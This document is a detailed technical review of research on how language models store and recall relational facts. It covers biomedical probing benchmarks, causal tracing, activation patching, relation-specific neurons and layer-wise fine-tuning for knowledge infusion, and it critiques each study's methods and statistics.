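The method also does not always bring out the knowledge stored in a model. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, by Sung, Lee and colleagues, introduced a similar benchmark, BioLAMA, at about the same time. It has 49,000 triples, and the best score the paper reported was 18.51% acc@5. When Meng and colleagues tried Contrastive-Probe on BioLAMA, PubMedBERT did well, scoring 35.14% acc@5 on the part taken from Wikidata. BioBERT scored only 4.51% on the same part, compared with 11.20% by ordinary blank-filling without tuning. Across the three parts of BioLAMA and the two measures, BioBERT scored lower with tuning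 than with blank-filling in five of six comparisons.

A low score after tuning does not show that a fact is missing, and Meng and colleagues rightly treat their scores as lower bounds. But if the method can bring out facts in one model and fail to in another, it may also work better for some relation types or numbers of layers than for others. A curve that compares relations or layers would then partly show how well the tuning worked.

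### Relations that peak at different steps

To check stability, Meng and colleagues tuned PubMedBERT on each of the ten samples and measured acc@1 at different numbers of steps. They plotted the nine relation types with the highest scores, along with the average over all 19. Each curve varied little between samples, but the curves differed greatly from one another, and the relation types reached their highest scores at different steps. The researchers concluded that developers should use different tuning depths for different relation types when they infuse knowledge, and they left further work on the idea for the future.

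The small spread makes it unlikely that the differences come from a lucky choice of sentences. But all ten runs used the same starting model, the same 1,000 queries per relation and the same template for each relation, so any quirk of those queries or templates would appear in every run.

MedLAMA has only one template per relation type, so the curve for "may prevent" could reflect the wording "may be able to prevent" as well as the relation. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, found that models tend to give similar answers to a template even when its subject changes. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of wording on MedLAMA itself, though they used newer models and asked them to judge statements as true or false. Llama 3 70B was right 86.6% of the time on plain template sentences, where guessing would score 50%,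 and 76.9% of the time on eight variants of each fact, which included reversed and negated forms. GPT-4o, tested on a smaller sample, fell from 85.8% to 81.7%. Repeating the step curves with several templates per relation would show whether the peaks come from the relations or the wording.

It also matters how much a relation's score drops when tuning stops at a step other than its best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "may treat" peaks at 12.0% after 100 steps and still scores 11.8% after 200. The difference is two queries out of 1,000, too small to justify a separate tuning schedule. If the score fell to 6%, a separate schedule might be worthwhile. A list of peaks doesn't show which case applies, and the peaks also come from the same queries that would be used to judge the gain. A fair test would choose the best step for each relation on half of its queries and measure the benefit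 on the other half.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the best number of steps differs between models and test sets and that they had no suitable validation set for choosing one. To compare models fairly, they stopped tuning at a fixed number of steps. Their discussion of limitations gives this number as 200, but their table of settings lists 150 as the value used for the reported results. The difference may not matter for the average, but it would for any relation whose score changes quickly between 150 and 200 steps.

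Relations may peak at different steps because tuning has two effects in turn. It may first teach the model to use the vector at the start marker for comparing texts, which would help every relation. It may then make the model better at matching halves of PubMed sentences, which could help some relations and hurt others. Halves of a sentence tend to share a topic, so a model that has specialised in matching them might rank things related to a drug above the disease the drug treats. Two findings support this explanation. The method does better on longer answers, which look more like half a sentence, and the best share of the sentence to blank out depends on the kind of query. If the explanation is right, the best step for a relation would reflect how closely the relation resembles the matching task more than what the model knows.

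### Cutting off the upper layers

Meng and colleagues applied Contrastive-Probe to versions of the models that kept only the first 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 layers, and to the full 12-layer models. On average, removing the last layer did little harm, but scores dropped sharply once the last three were gone. This broadly agrees with Wallat and colleagues' findings on the frozen BERT.

When the researchers plotted PubMedBERT's results by relation type, some curves did not follow the average. Their example is relation 11, "associated morphology of", which links a tissue abnormality to a disease. They write that with only three layers, PubMedBERT "achieves the best accuracy (>15%)" on this relation.

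That sentence may mean that the relation scores higher with three layers than with any larger number, which would be direct evidence that its best layer is an early one. It could also mean that, among the 19 relation types, this one scores highest when the model has three layers. In that case its score could keep rising up to layer 12, and its best layer could be the same as that of the other relations. The researchers present the result as an example of relations following different trends, which fits the first meaning slightly better. Either way, three layers are enough to answer a substantial share of these queries, which needs an explanation.

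Cutting a model is a stronger test than probing in one respect. A three-layer model has no layers 4 to 12, so its answers must come from its token vectors, its three layers and the brief tuning. If the answers reflect facts, those facts cannot be stored only in the upper layers. A failure is much harder to interpret. Layer 10 was always present during the original training, so the vectors after layer 9 are in a form that suits it. A cut model may still hold a fact, but in a form that a few hundred steps of tuning can't turn into a useful text vector. The drop after removing three layers therefore doesn't show that this quarter of the stack held most of the knowledge.

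The experiment measures how much knowledge brief tuning can recover from the first L layers together, although Meng and colleagues describe it as a way to find out how much is stored in each layer. Layer 5 is never tested without layers 1 to 4, and tuning changes the weights before the measurement. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) avoids the second problem by freezing the model and training simple classifiers on the outputs of every layer, including the separate outputs of attention and the MLP.

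If every cut model was also tuned for the same number of steps, the comparison between layers depended on where that number fell on each model's curve. Suppose a relation peaks after 100 steps in the three-layer model and after 300 in the full one. At 200 steps, the small model is past its peak and the full model has not reached its own. Either could score higher, depending on how steep the two curves are, and the difference would look like an effect of layer depth even though it partly reflected the choice of 200 steps.

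The researchers suggest that the differences between layers help to explain why relations need different numbers of steps, but they varied layers and steps in separate experiments, which cannot test this. Varying them together would have taken about an hour of tuning on the two graphics cards they used, because six model sizes and ten samples of sentences make 60 runs of less than a minute each. Saving the model at several points in each run would have let them score every combination of layer, step and relation.

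It would help to report more than the peak from such a grid. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* also computes a centre of mass for each curve, which is the average layer number weighted by the accuracy at each layer:

centre of mass = Σ (layer × accuracy) / Σ accuracy

A model with layers numbered 0 to 3 might have accuracies of 20%, 60%, 61% and 60%. The peak is at layer 2, and the centre of mass is 1.80. If the last accuracy were 62%, the peak would move to layer 3, but the centre of mass would only rise to 1.81. A difference between two relations that appears in the peak but not in the centre of mass is therefore probably noise on a flat curve. However, the centre of mass also changes little when a peak is real but narrow, so both measures are useful.

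### Shared words as an explanation

The obvious alternative explanation for relation 11 is that its queries contain their answers. The paper's example of an easy query is "Posttraumatic arteriovenous fistula is associated morphology of ____", and the answer is "Traumatic arteriovenous fistula". A model can match those two names without any medical knowledge if it produces similar vectors for texts that share words, and three layers are probably plenty for that.

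How much shared words contribute overall can be seen by comparing the full set with the hard set. These are the ten-sample averages for the models without infused knowledge:

| Model | acc@10, full set | acc@10, hard set | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.96% | 3.27% | 53% |
| ClinicalBERT | 8.64% | 5.45% | 37% |
| BioBERT | 15.46% | 12.59% | 19% |
| SciBERT | 18.11% | 14.64% | 19% |
| BlueBERT | 19.87% | 18.18% | 9% |
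| PubMedBERT | 24.31% | 21.74% | 11% |

PubMedBERT loses only about a tenth of its score, so shared words cannot account for most of its correct answers. BERT, which has much less medical knowledge, loses more than half. Weaker models generally depend more on the easy queries. With only three of its 12 layers, PubMedBERT is also weak on average, so shared words probably account for more of its score than the full model's 11%. These losses are averages over all relation types, and the effect could be far larger for a relation like "associated morphology of", where both names describe the same abnormality. The layer curve for relation 11 on hard queries alone would resolve much of this uncertainty.

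The hard set still contains some clues. For example, the correct answers to the query "Invasive Papillary Breast Carcinoma disease mapped to gene ____" are "ERBB2 Gene" and "CCND1 Gene". The word "gene" in the template does not identify the correct gene, but it narrows the candidates to names containing "Gene". Six of the 19 templates have "gene" or "gene product" next to the subject or the blank, so the word could affect several curves, and it is available to the model from the first layer on.

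The model's wrong answers also suggest that it relies heavily on resemblance to the query. The appendix lists PubMedBERT's top five answers to the query "Refractory Monomorphic Post-Transplant Lymphoproliferative Disorder may have ____". According to UMLS, the correct answers are swollen lymph nodes, an aggressive clinical course, and disease outside the lymph nodes. One of the five, "Aggressive Clinical Course", is correct, and the other four are names of the same disorder or close variants of it, such as "Early post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder". By contrast, for moexipril, a blood-pressure drug, PubMedBERT's first answer was "Essential Hypertension", which shares no word with the query. The model evidently uses both knowledge and resemblance, in proportions that differ by relation.

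This also bears on a claim that the scores are too low. Meng and colleagues had an expert in cell biology rate the top ten answers to 15 queries, 150 answers in all. UMLS listed 13 of them as correct. The expert gave full marks to 20 more, so the researchers conclude that the true rate is 22% (33 of 150), not 8.67%. These percentages are shares of answers, so they aren't comparable with the acc@10 scores elsewhere in the study, which are shares of queries. Some of the extra answers also add little. For the query about the transplant disorder, the expert accepted several variants of the disorder's own name. For "The gene product Tuberin is encoded by gene ____", the expert accepted "Tuberin" as well as the gene TSC2. UMLS surely lacks some correct answers, but accepting the subject as its own answer rewards the shortcut that the hard set was designed to exclude.

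Newer studies of unchanged models make it plausible that surface clues produce early peaks. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1, probes for surface-level properties such as tense already score highly in early layers, while scores for more abstract properties such as truth peak in the middle layers. These properties are not medical relations, but the pattern fits the idea that "associated morphology of" is mainly a matter of matching names.

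Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes for separate relations on five language models and tested them on subjects the probes had not seen. The best layer was in the upper half of the stack, but probes on the starting vectors, before the first layer, already gave some correct answers. A similar baseline would be easy to add to the biomedical study. A model with no layers, only token vectors averaged over each text, could go through the same tuning and answer the same queries. If it also did well on relation 11, the three-layer result could be explained without stored facts.

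### From recovering facts to adding them

Meng and colleagues tentatively propose, based on the two sets of curves, that "layer-wise and relation-wise training could be the key" to infusing facts effectively. They did not run an experiment that infuses facts this way.

This proposal goes well beyond their results. Contrastive-Probe is valuable as a probe because it adds no medical facts, as the argument about random sentences is meant to establish, whereas infusion is intended to add them. The number of steps that best exposes what a model has already learned about "may treat" need not be the number that best adds new treatments. A relation might need few steps to expose because the training data contained many examples of it, but many steps to extend because the new triples concern rare drugs.

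The layer result has a similar gap, because the experiment varied how many layers were present, while layer-wise infusion would vary which layers are tuned. Removing layers 4 to 12 is different from keeping all 12 and tuning only the first three, since the new information would then have to pass through nine frozen layers, which may amplify it, leave it unused or overwrite it. A relation recoverable from three layers could still be best taught by changing layer 8.

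Tuning each relation to a different depth is also difficult in practice, because the relations share one set of weights and training on one changes the weights the others use. If two relations do best after different numbers of steps, a developer cannot stop training the first and continue with the second without affecting the first. A separate LoRA adapter for each relation would avoid this, but the system would then need a way to choose an adapter for questions that don't name their relation or that involve several.

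A direct test would infuse the same triples in three runs with the same total amount of training. The first run would use a single set of layers and a single stopping point for all relations. The second would use the layer and step that looked best for each relation on separate data. The third would assign the second run's layers and steps to the relations at random, to test whether matching them to relations is what helps. The test queries would need new wording and no words in common with their answers. If the third run did as well as the second, the benefit would come from spreading the training across layers and steps, and the curves for individual relations would be of no use to a developer.

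## Intervening on activations: when the relation and the entity take effect

Probes show what information can be recovered from a model's layers, but testing what the model uses requires an intervention. Popovič and Färber make this distinction about their own analysis of attention heads, which explains how their probe produces its output but may not match how the model computes its answer. An intervention changes an internal state partway through a run, and the later layers then run as usual. If the answer changes as expected, those layers must have used something that differs between the old state and the new one.

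The usual method is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and replace one of its vectors with the vector from the same position and layer in a run on "The capital of Japan is". If the model now answers "Tokyo", that vector carried the information the later layers use to distinguish Japan from France. If the answer doesn't change, the test is inconclusive. Neither result identifies the weights that hold the fact.

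### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), is a version of activation patching that corrupts the prompt and then restores one state at a time. (This is not the Meng who led the biomedical study.) *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which worked mainly with GPT-J, gives an example of the three runs the method requires.

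In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of", and a program saves every vector. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the noised run, the program adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's four tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le"), and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001. The restored run uses the same noise, but at one token and one layer the program puts back the saved clean vector. The remaining layers then compute with that one repair in place. The tracing effect of the repaired state is

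effect = P(Seattle | noised subject, restored state) − P(Seattle | noised subject)

Dividing by the gap between the clean and noised runs puts facts with different starting probabilities on one scale:

fractional effect = effect / [P(Seattle | clean subject) − P(Seattle | noised subject)]

If restoring the vector at "le" after some layer raised the probability to 0.60 (an invented number), the effect would be 0.599 and the fractional effect 0.599/0.922, or 65%. The prompt has nine tokens and GPT-J has 28 layers, so a full trace takes 252 restored runs.

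Meng, Bau and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring only the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention. The researchers inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. They also conjectured that any of those layers could store any fact equally well, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that each relation type has its own best layer.

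Their curve is an average, and single facts often depart from it. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, and many had their largest effect in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the average peak. (They also found that a fact's peak hardly predicts which layer is best to edit.) *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) likewise reports a less stable pattern than the original. This variation is consistent with differences between relation types but is not evidence of them, since facts of a single relation might vary just as much.

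The method's resolution is also limited. Restoring one MLP's output usually has little effect, so researchers restore a window of neighbouring layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still does this for a newer kind of model that generates text by filling in blanks. The window in the Space Needle example covers ten layers, more than a third of GPT-J. A peak in such a plot therefore marks a range of layers, and two relations whose peaks are three layers apart might take effect at the same depth.

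*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) runs the test in reverse, copying a noised state into an otherwise clean run and measuring how far the probability of the right answer falls. This tests whether the model needs the clean state to produce the answer, whereas restoring a clean state tests whether that state is enough to recover it. The two tests can give different results if the model has the same information in two places.

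### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues used a different intervention on GPT-2 and GPT-J, stopping the prompt's last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a few layers at a time. Their three-stage account of recall is still the standard starting point. In the first stage, for the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", early MLPs add many attributes of the company to the vector at the subject's last token, "Music". Cancelling those MLPs in GPT-2 removed about 88% of the related words that the researchers could read from the vector. In the second stage, attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the prompt's last token. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. In the third stage, attention heads in the upper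 layers extract the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple", from the subject's vector. Blocking attention to the subject in those layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. The account describes the typical case, since the researchers saw attention produce the answer this way for 68% of queries.

Later work has complicated each part of this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the subject's last token. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) describe recall as a sum of several mechanisms. One is a set of "relation heads", which attend to the relation words and raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation, whatever the subject. For "capital of", such a head would favour Paris, Tokyo and Rome alike. This helps explain why a model's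 wrong answers are often of the right kind.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) object to patching because overwriting a vector can delete other information in it. They instead moved weights between a fine-tuned model and its original version, which tests more directly where training stored information. The model extracted facts learned in fine-tuning while processing the entity, then recalled them again in later layers before the answer.

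### Relation first, entity later

Agarwal patched the prompt's last token to measure how far apart the relation and the entity take effect. The experiments covered four decoders with 28 to 36 layers (two Llama models, Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-2) and eight prompt families, which include capitals, languages, plurals and chemical symbols. In each trial, the model processes one prompt while the last token's vector comes from another. With "The capital of France is" as the prompt that receives the vector, the informative outcomes are:

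| Prompt that supplies the vector | New answer | What the vector changed |
|---|---|---|
| The official language of France is | French | The relation |
| The capital of Japan is | Tokyo | The entity |
| The official language of Japan is | French | The relation only |
| The official language of Japan is | Japanese | The relation and the entity |

Agarwal defined the onset of control as the first layer at which the patch changes the answer as expected in more than 40% of trials, and still does so at the next layer tested. By this measure, the relation takes control 10 to 16 layers before the entity, a gap of 31–44% of the model's depth. The order was the same in all four models at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the gap was 10 to 20 layers at the 20% threshold and 4 to 10 at the 50% threshold. Agarwal also tested only every second layer, so there is much stronger evidence for the order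 than for any particular number.

The first row of the table is ambiguous because "French" is also the complete answer to the other prompt, so the vector might have carried the finished answer without the relation. Taking the vector from the prompt about Japan's language removes the ambiguity. At the best middle layer in each model, patching this vector produced the "French" kind of answer in 79–86% of trials and the "Japanese" kind in at most 11%. The last token's vector at that depth therefore causes later layers to produce a language but doesn't determine which country's language it is.

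In Agarwal's "both-change competition", the two prompts differ in relation and entity, as in the last two rows, and Agarwal tallies the outcomes at every tested depth. "French" dominates in the middle layers and "Japanese" in the late ones, and the switch comes within two layers of the entity's onset in every model. Agarwal labels the "Japanese" outcome a win for the entity, but "Japanese" is the complete answer to the other prompt. If only the entity had taken effect, the outcome would be "Tokyo". The late vector may instead contain the answer the model is about to give. In late layers, vectors from unrelated prompts also overwrote the answer in 92–97% of trials at their peak, which fits that reading.

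Agarwal then tested whether the model lacks information about the entity until the late layers. Copying the vector at "Japan" into the position of "France" switched the answer in 90–100% of trials in early and middle layers. Copying the last token's vector at those depths worked in about 2.4% of trials, or two of 83. In the late layers, copying the last token's vector worked in 88–97% of trials and copying the entity's in only 2–4%. The early success is expected, because replacing the vector for "France" in the first layers is almost the same as typing "Japan". The depth at which this stops working is more informative. By then the last token's vector already contains the information needed from "France", so changing the country's vector rarely changes the answer.

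These experiments separate two parts of a single act of recall, but they do not show that "capital of" and "language of" reside in different layers. The relation curve averages over six pairs of relations and the entity curve over eight prompt families, and Agarwal reports no onset for any single family. The published result could occur even if both relations took effect at the last token in the same layer. Analyzing the families separately would also leave little data, since three of them contain only 12 items each. All eight templates put the relation before the entity, although Geva and colleagues found the same order of events whichever came first in the prompt.

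In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that a vector at the last token also carries more than a relation. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small decoder, on invented capitals written as plain statements. The tuned model could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly every country but "- Capital of X:" for none. Replacing the vector just before the answer with one from the plain statement raised success on the second wording from 0% to 96%. A vector from another fact could also help, even one from a different relation. Much of the effect came from a single direction in the vector, and the direction found with birth years worked almost as well for capitals (91%) as the one found with capitals (92%).

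Part of what the last token needs for recall is thus common to different relations and depends on the wording of the request. Agarwal's templates all end in "is", which keeps that part fairly constant. When comparing relations whose queries end differently, one could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of relation type.

### Several paths to one fact

The three-stage account treats subject enrichment as one long stage. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tried to find out which layers within that stage a given fact requires. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and for each model they used 2,000 prompts that it completes correctly. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

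The first operation, locking, copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer unchanged into every higher layer, so the name gets no further processing. The necessary processing ends at the earliest layer where the name can be locked and the model still answers "German".

The second operation, isolating, finds which layers before that point the model can skip. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The program feeds the vectors for Gates into the skipped layers, then feeds the vectors for Merkel from before the gap into the next layer it keeps. If the answer is still "German", the model did not need the skipped layers. The search makes the longest jump that keeps the answer "German" each time, and the layers it lands on form a minimal path. In the paper's illustration, jumping from the starting vectors into layer 5 produces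 "English", but jumping into layer 4 still produces "German", and from there the search can jump to layer 8.

The researchers looked for a second path to the same fact by repeating the search without requiring it to finish by the original end point. The lengths in the table count the starting vector as one step.

| Average or share of prompts | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
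| Last layer of the first path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the first path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Hardly any fact needed only one layer. Skipping layers was common in Qwen, but two-thirds of Llama's first paths used every layer up to the end point, so "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen much better. The second paths were longer and deeper, and skipped an average of 6.5 layers in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

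Hochman and colleagues gave the higher layers the vector from the end of the first path but put another entity's vectors in all the layers below. Llama then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%, apparently because later tokens also needed earlier versions of the entity's vector.

The depth of the second path depends partly on the procedure. When the researchers stopped feeding another entity's vectors into the skipped layers and used the latest vectors for the right entity, the path's average end moved from layer 13.9 to 17.7 in Llama and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen, while its length changed little. The researchers suggest that the conflicting vectors had caused the model to compute the answer earlier. They leave open whether a model uses the second path at all in an ordinary run, or whether the path is a leftover from training that only works during an intervention.

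The paper compares relation types that have at least 50 prompts. In some cases a broad relation such as "continent" needed fewer layers than a specific one such as "headquarters", and the maps of layer use differed between relations in more than path length. Of the intervention results here, this comes closest to supporting the claim that relation types depend on different layers. But Hochman and colleagues call the examples anecdotal, and the ranking of relations by path length differed between Llama and Qwen, and between first and second paths within each model. If a relation needs a long path in one model and a short one in another, its depth is specific to the model and the procedure used to measure it.

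When a model can retrieve a fact in more than one way, it is hard to say which layer stores it. If a model can get Merkel's mother tongue from layer 4 or, failing that, from layer 14, disabling either layer alone leaves the answer intact, so a test by removal locates the fact in neither. A test that restores one layer's contribution to a damaged run may locate it in both. And if the first route needs layers 2, 4 and 5 together, disabling any one of them breaks that route, though none of the three holds the fact alone. An experiment can establish that a certain set of layers is enough to produce the answer, or that the model cannot produce it without them, under a stated intervention. A relation's best layer for probing may still be a useful place to read from, but a successful probe does not establish that the fact is stored there.

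There is also evidence of tighter localisation, but for entities rather than relations. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity across many prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidates for 99% of 200 popular entities were in layers 0–5. Multiplying the output of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The intervention had a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities. Reversing a neuron's output is more drastic than silencing it, because it adds the opposite of the usual signal. The effects were also weaker in the other six models tested.

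This is compatible with redundant paths. A neuron that identifies Obama early on could be necessary for recalling any fact about him, even if several sets of later layers can then supply his birthplace. The neuron itself would not contain the birthplace.

### Neurons that respond to a relation

The closest equivalent for relations is *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They studied 12 relations in two versions of Llama 2 (2023), the 7B with 32 layers and the 13B with 40. For each relation, they collected prompts that the model answers correctly and four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each MLP neuron's output over the tokens of a prompt and scored the neuron by how well this average separated the two groups of prompts. They treated the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the 7B model,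 as specific to the relation.

For nearly every relation, most of these neurons are in the middle layers, with "mother" in the 13B model the one clear exception. So the relations in this study differ far more in which neurons they use than in how deep those neurons are. A curve of scores by layer could not show this difference, and choosing separate layers for each relation would make little use of it.

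To test whether the model relies on these neurons, Liu and colleagues switched them off by setting their outputs to zero, then asked 50 questions per relation about subjects not used to select the neurons. Accuracy fell by varying amounts for most relations, whereas switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. In the 7B model, switching off only 50 neurons cut accuracy on "constellation", which was also the relation Popovič and Färber's probe identified most reliably, from 80% to 50%. Accuracy on "occupation" was still about 20% after 50,000 neurons were switched off. Liu and colleagues suspect that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons.

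Redundancy appears at this scale as well. Across the 12 relations, the 7B model answered 103 questions correctly with the top 1,000 neurons off but incorrectly with the top 3,000 off. Switching off only the additional 2,000 neurons made the model get 25 of these questions wrong. The other 78 answers failed only when both groups were off, so neither group was indispensable for them on its own.

Relations also share neurons. In the 7B model, "mother" and "father" share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and "occupation" and "position in a sport" share 297. Two random sets of that size would share about 11. "Mother" and "father" also have many subjects in common in the data, which probably inflates their overlap. Sharing makes it harder to intervene on one relation without affecting others. Switching off the neurons for a person's sport also hurt answers about the position they play, presumably because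 the position depends on the sport. But accuracy on "mother" rose when the researchers switched off the neurons for any of five other relations.

The neurons might respond to the wording of a relation's prompts rather than to the relation itself, because the new questions used the same templates as the prompts used to select the neurons. Liu and colleagues translated the questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese and switched off the neurons they had found with English prompts. Accuracy fell for most relations in nearly all of these languages, so English wording alone cannot explain the effect. In the 13B model, though, switching off the neurons for a landmark's country eliminated correct answers in English but did not reduce accuracy in German.

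The 13B and 7B models differ in which relations share neurons, although both had the same training data. In the 13B model, relations that involve a location share many neurons, and switching off the neurons for a landmark's country damages several of the other location relations. Doing the same in the 7B model does not.

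## Training chosen layers, for longer or shorter

A developer who wants to add facts to a model, rather than recover facts it already stores, has to decide which layers to train and for how long. Researchers have mostly studied these two decisions separately.

### Early, middle and late layers

Ramnauth and Scassellati compared adding LoRA to all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with adding it to a block of eight early, middle or late layers. With each set-up, they taught the model five kinds of material, using 25 items of each. Lexical binding attaches a made-up word to a familiar concept ("daxel" means bird). Factual association covers invented facts (Lumo is the capital of Norvessa). The other three kinds are rules of behaviour, causes with their effects, and procedures whose steps must all be complete.

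Each trained model received three scores. Acquisition is its average accuracy on direct and reworded questions, such as "What is the capital of Norvessa?" Transfer is its accuracy on less direct questions about the item, such as "Which city is Norvessa governed from?" Boundedness is its accuracy on questions where the new knowledge should not lead it to agree or act. For example, it should answer no to "Is Norvessa's capital Merin?"

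Some kinds of material need more training examples than others. The researchers therefore trained all layers with various numbers of examples per item and kept the smallest number that came within 95% of the best acquisition and transfer. This was ten for lexical binding and eight for factual association. For facts, acquisition rose from 51.7% with six examples per item to 89.6% with eight and 90.1% with ten. But this calibration used only the all-layer set-up, so a block of eight layers might do better with more examples.

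| Layers with LoRA | New words: acquisition | New words: transfer | New words: boundedness | Facts: acquisition | Facts: transfer | Facts: boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 84.9% | 39.7% | 89.6% | 82.0% | 33.3% |
| Early | 97.2% | 40.6% | 68.0% | 32.4% | 20.4% | 37.6% |
| Middle | 86.4% | 50.7% | 44.2% | 38.0% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| Late | 76.3% | 55.0% | 33.7% | 52.1% | 63.1% | 57.1% |

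Training only the early layers taught new words almost as well as training all layers, but transfer was about half as high. For facts, the early block did worst of the three on acquisition and transfer, and the late block did best, though its acquisition was still 37 points below that from training all layers. A set of layers can score well on boundedness partly because training it taught the model less. Before any training, the model scored 99.3% on the boundedness questions for facts because it had no new fact to misapply.

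All-layer training also had four times as many trainable weights as single-block training. To check whether this explained its better results, Ramnauth and Scassellati made the numbers about the same by changing LoRA's rank, the width of its narrow matrices. In one control they raised the rank for single-block training from 8 to 32, and in the other they lowered it for all-layer training from 8 to 2. The results for facts barely changed in either case. In the low-rank control, acquisition was 87.2% for all layers, 50.9% for the late block and 35.2% for the early block. Spreading a fixed number of trainable weights over all layers therefore worked much better than concentrating them in any one block.

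The results for new words are less stable. In the low-rank control, the early block had worse boundedness than all-layer training (46.4% against 51.1%) and better transfer (64.2% against 52.9%), the reverse of the main experiment. The early block had the same layers and rank in both experiments, but in the main experiment its boundedness was 68.0% and its transfer 40.6%. Each figure averages only three runs, and such large differences between nominally identical set-ups leave little basis for a conclusion about transfer or boundedness. The early block's acquisition was high again, at 97.5%.

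Ramnauth and Scassellati pooled facts about capitals, people's inventions and people's institutes into a single category, factual association, and did not compare relation types within it. Their contrast between words and facts comes closest to such a comparison, since "means" links a word to a concept. But the two kinds of material also differ in their answers, because the model already produces the word "bird" fluently but has to learn to produce the name "Lumo". Learning to produce a new name might by itself favour later layers.

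Another method gave the opposite order for facts. *InfuserKI* (2024) placed adapters, small trainable modules added to a frozen model, beside the feed-forward parts of layers 3–12, 13–22 or 23–32. The model learned new facts best with adapters in the bottom block and worst with them in the top one. The paper suggests that upper layers depend on information from lower ones, so a gap lower down limits what an adapter near the top can do. The two studies used different modules and different facts, and either difference could explain the conflict. Until someone varies them one at a time, the rule that facts belong in late layers is too broad, even for a single tuning site shared by all relations.

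### More epochs, and their cost

In 2021, Wallat and colleagues trained the original BERT on the LAMA facts for one, two or ten epochs, then queried it for the same facts. The training sentences used the query templates, so the scores mainly measure memorisation. The facts came from four sets: Google-RE (births and deaths), T-REx, ConceptNet (common sense) and a small set adapted from SQuAD.

| Training | Google-RE, P@1 | T-REx, P@1 | ConceptNet, P@1 | SQuAD, P@1 | Error on ordinary blanks |
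|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 29% | 15% | 13% | 2.12 |
| 1 epoch | 11% | 44% | 36% | 36% | 2.88 |
| 2 epochs | 12% | 48% | 53% | 75% | 3.45 |
| 10 epochs | 96% | 87% | 88% | 99% | 5.42 |

The table does not show that facts about births and deaths need far more epochs than the others, because the researchers did not shuffle the data. In every epoch, BERT went through the four sets in the order of the table, so it trained on about 46,800 other facts between the last Google-RE fact and the test. The 305 SQuAD facts came at the end. After one or two epochs, the scores of the three larger sets differ partly because BERT had more time to forget the earlier ones, and the experiment cannot separate this from any difference between relation types. Order does not explain everything, since Google-RE came first but scores higher than T-REx after ten epochs. Many T-REx subjects have several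 correct objects, and BERT can rank only one of them first, which may limit the T-REx score.

After the extra epochs, BERT had memorised nearly all the facts but lost much of its general ability to fill in blanks. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, an error of 2.12 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 12% for the right word, and an error of 5.42 to 0.4%.

The wording of the training text mattered as well. When Wallat and colleagues trained on the original passages that contained the facts, ten epochs raised T-REx only to 36% and Google-RE only to 17%, while ConceptNet and SQuAD still reached 86% and 99%. They take the low scores as a sign of limited capacity, since the passages also contain many other facts. A mismatch between training and test wording could also explain the scores. ConceptNet's queries are ordinary sentences with one word blanked out, so its training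 and test wording probably differed much less than T-REx's.

### How quickly models learn different facts

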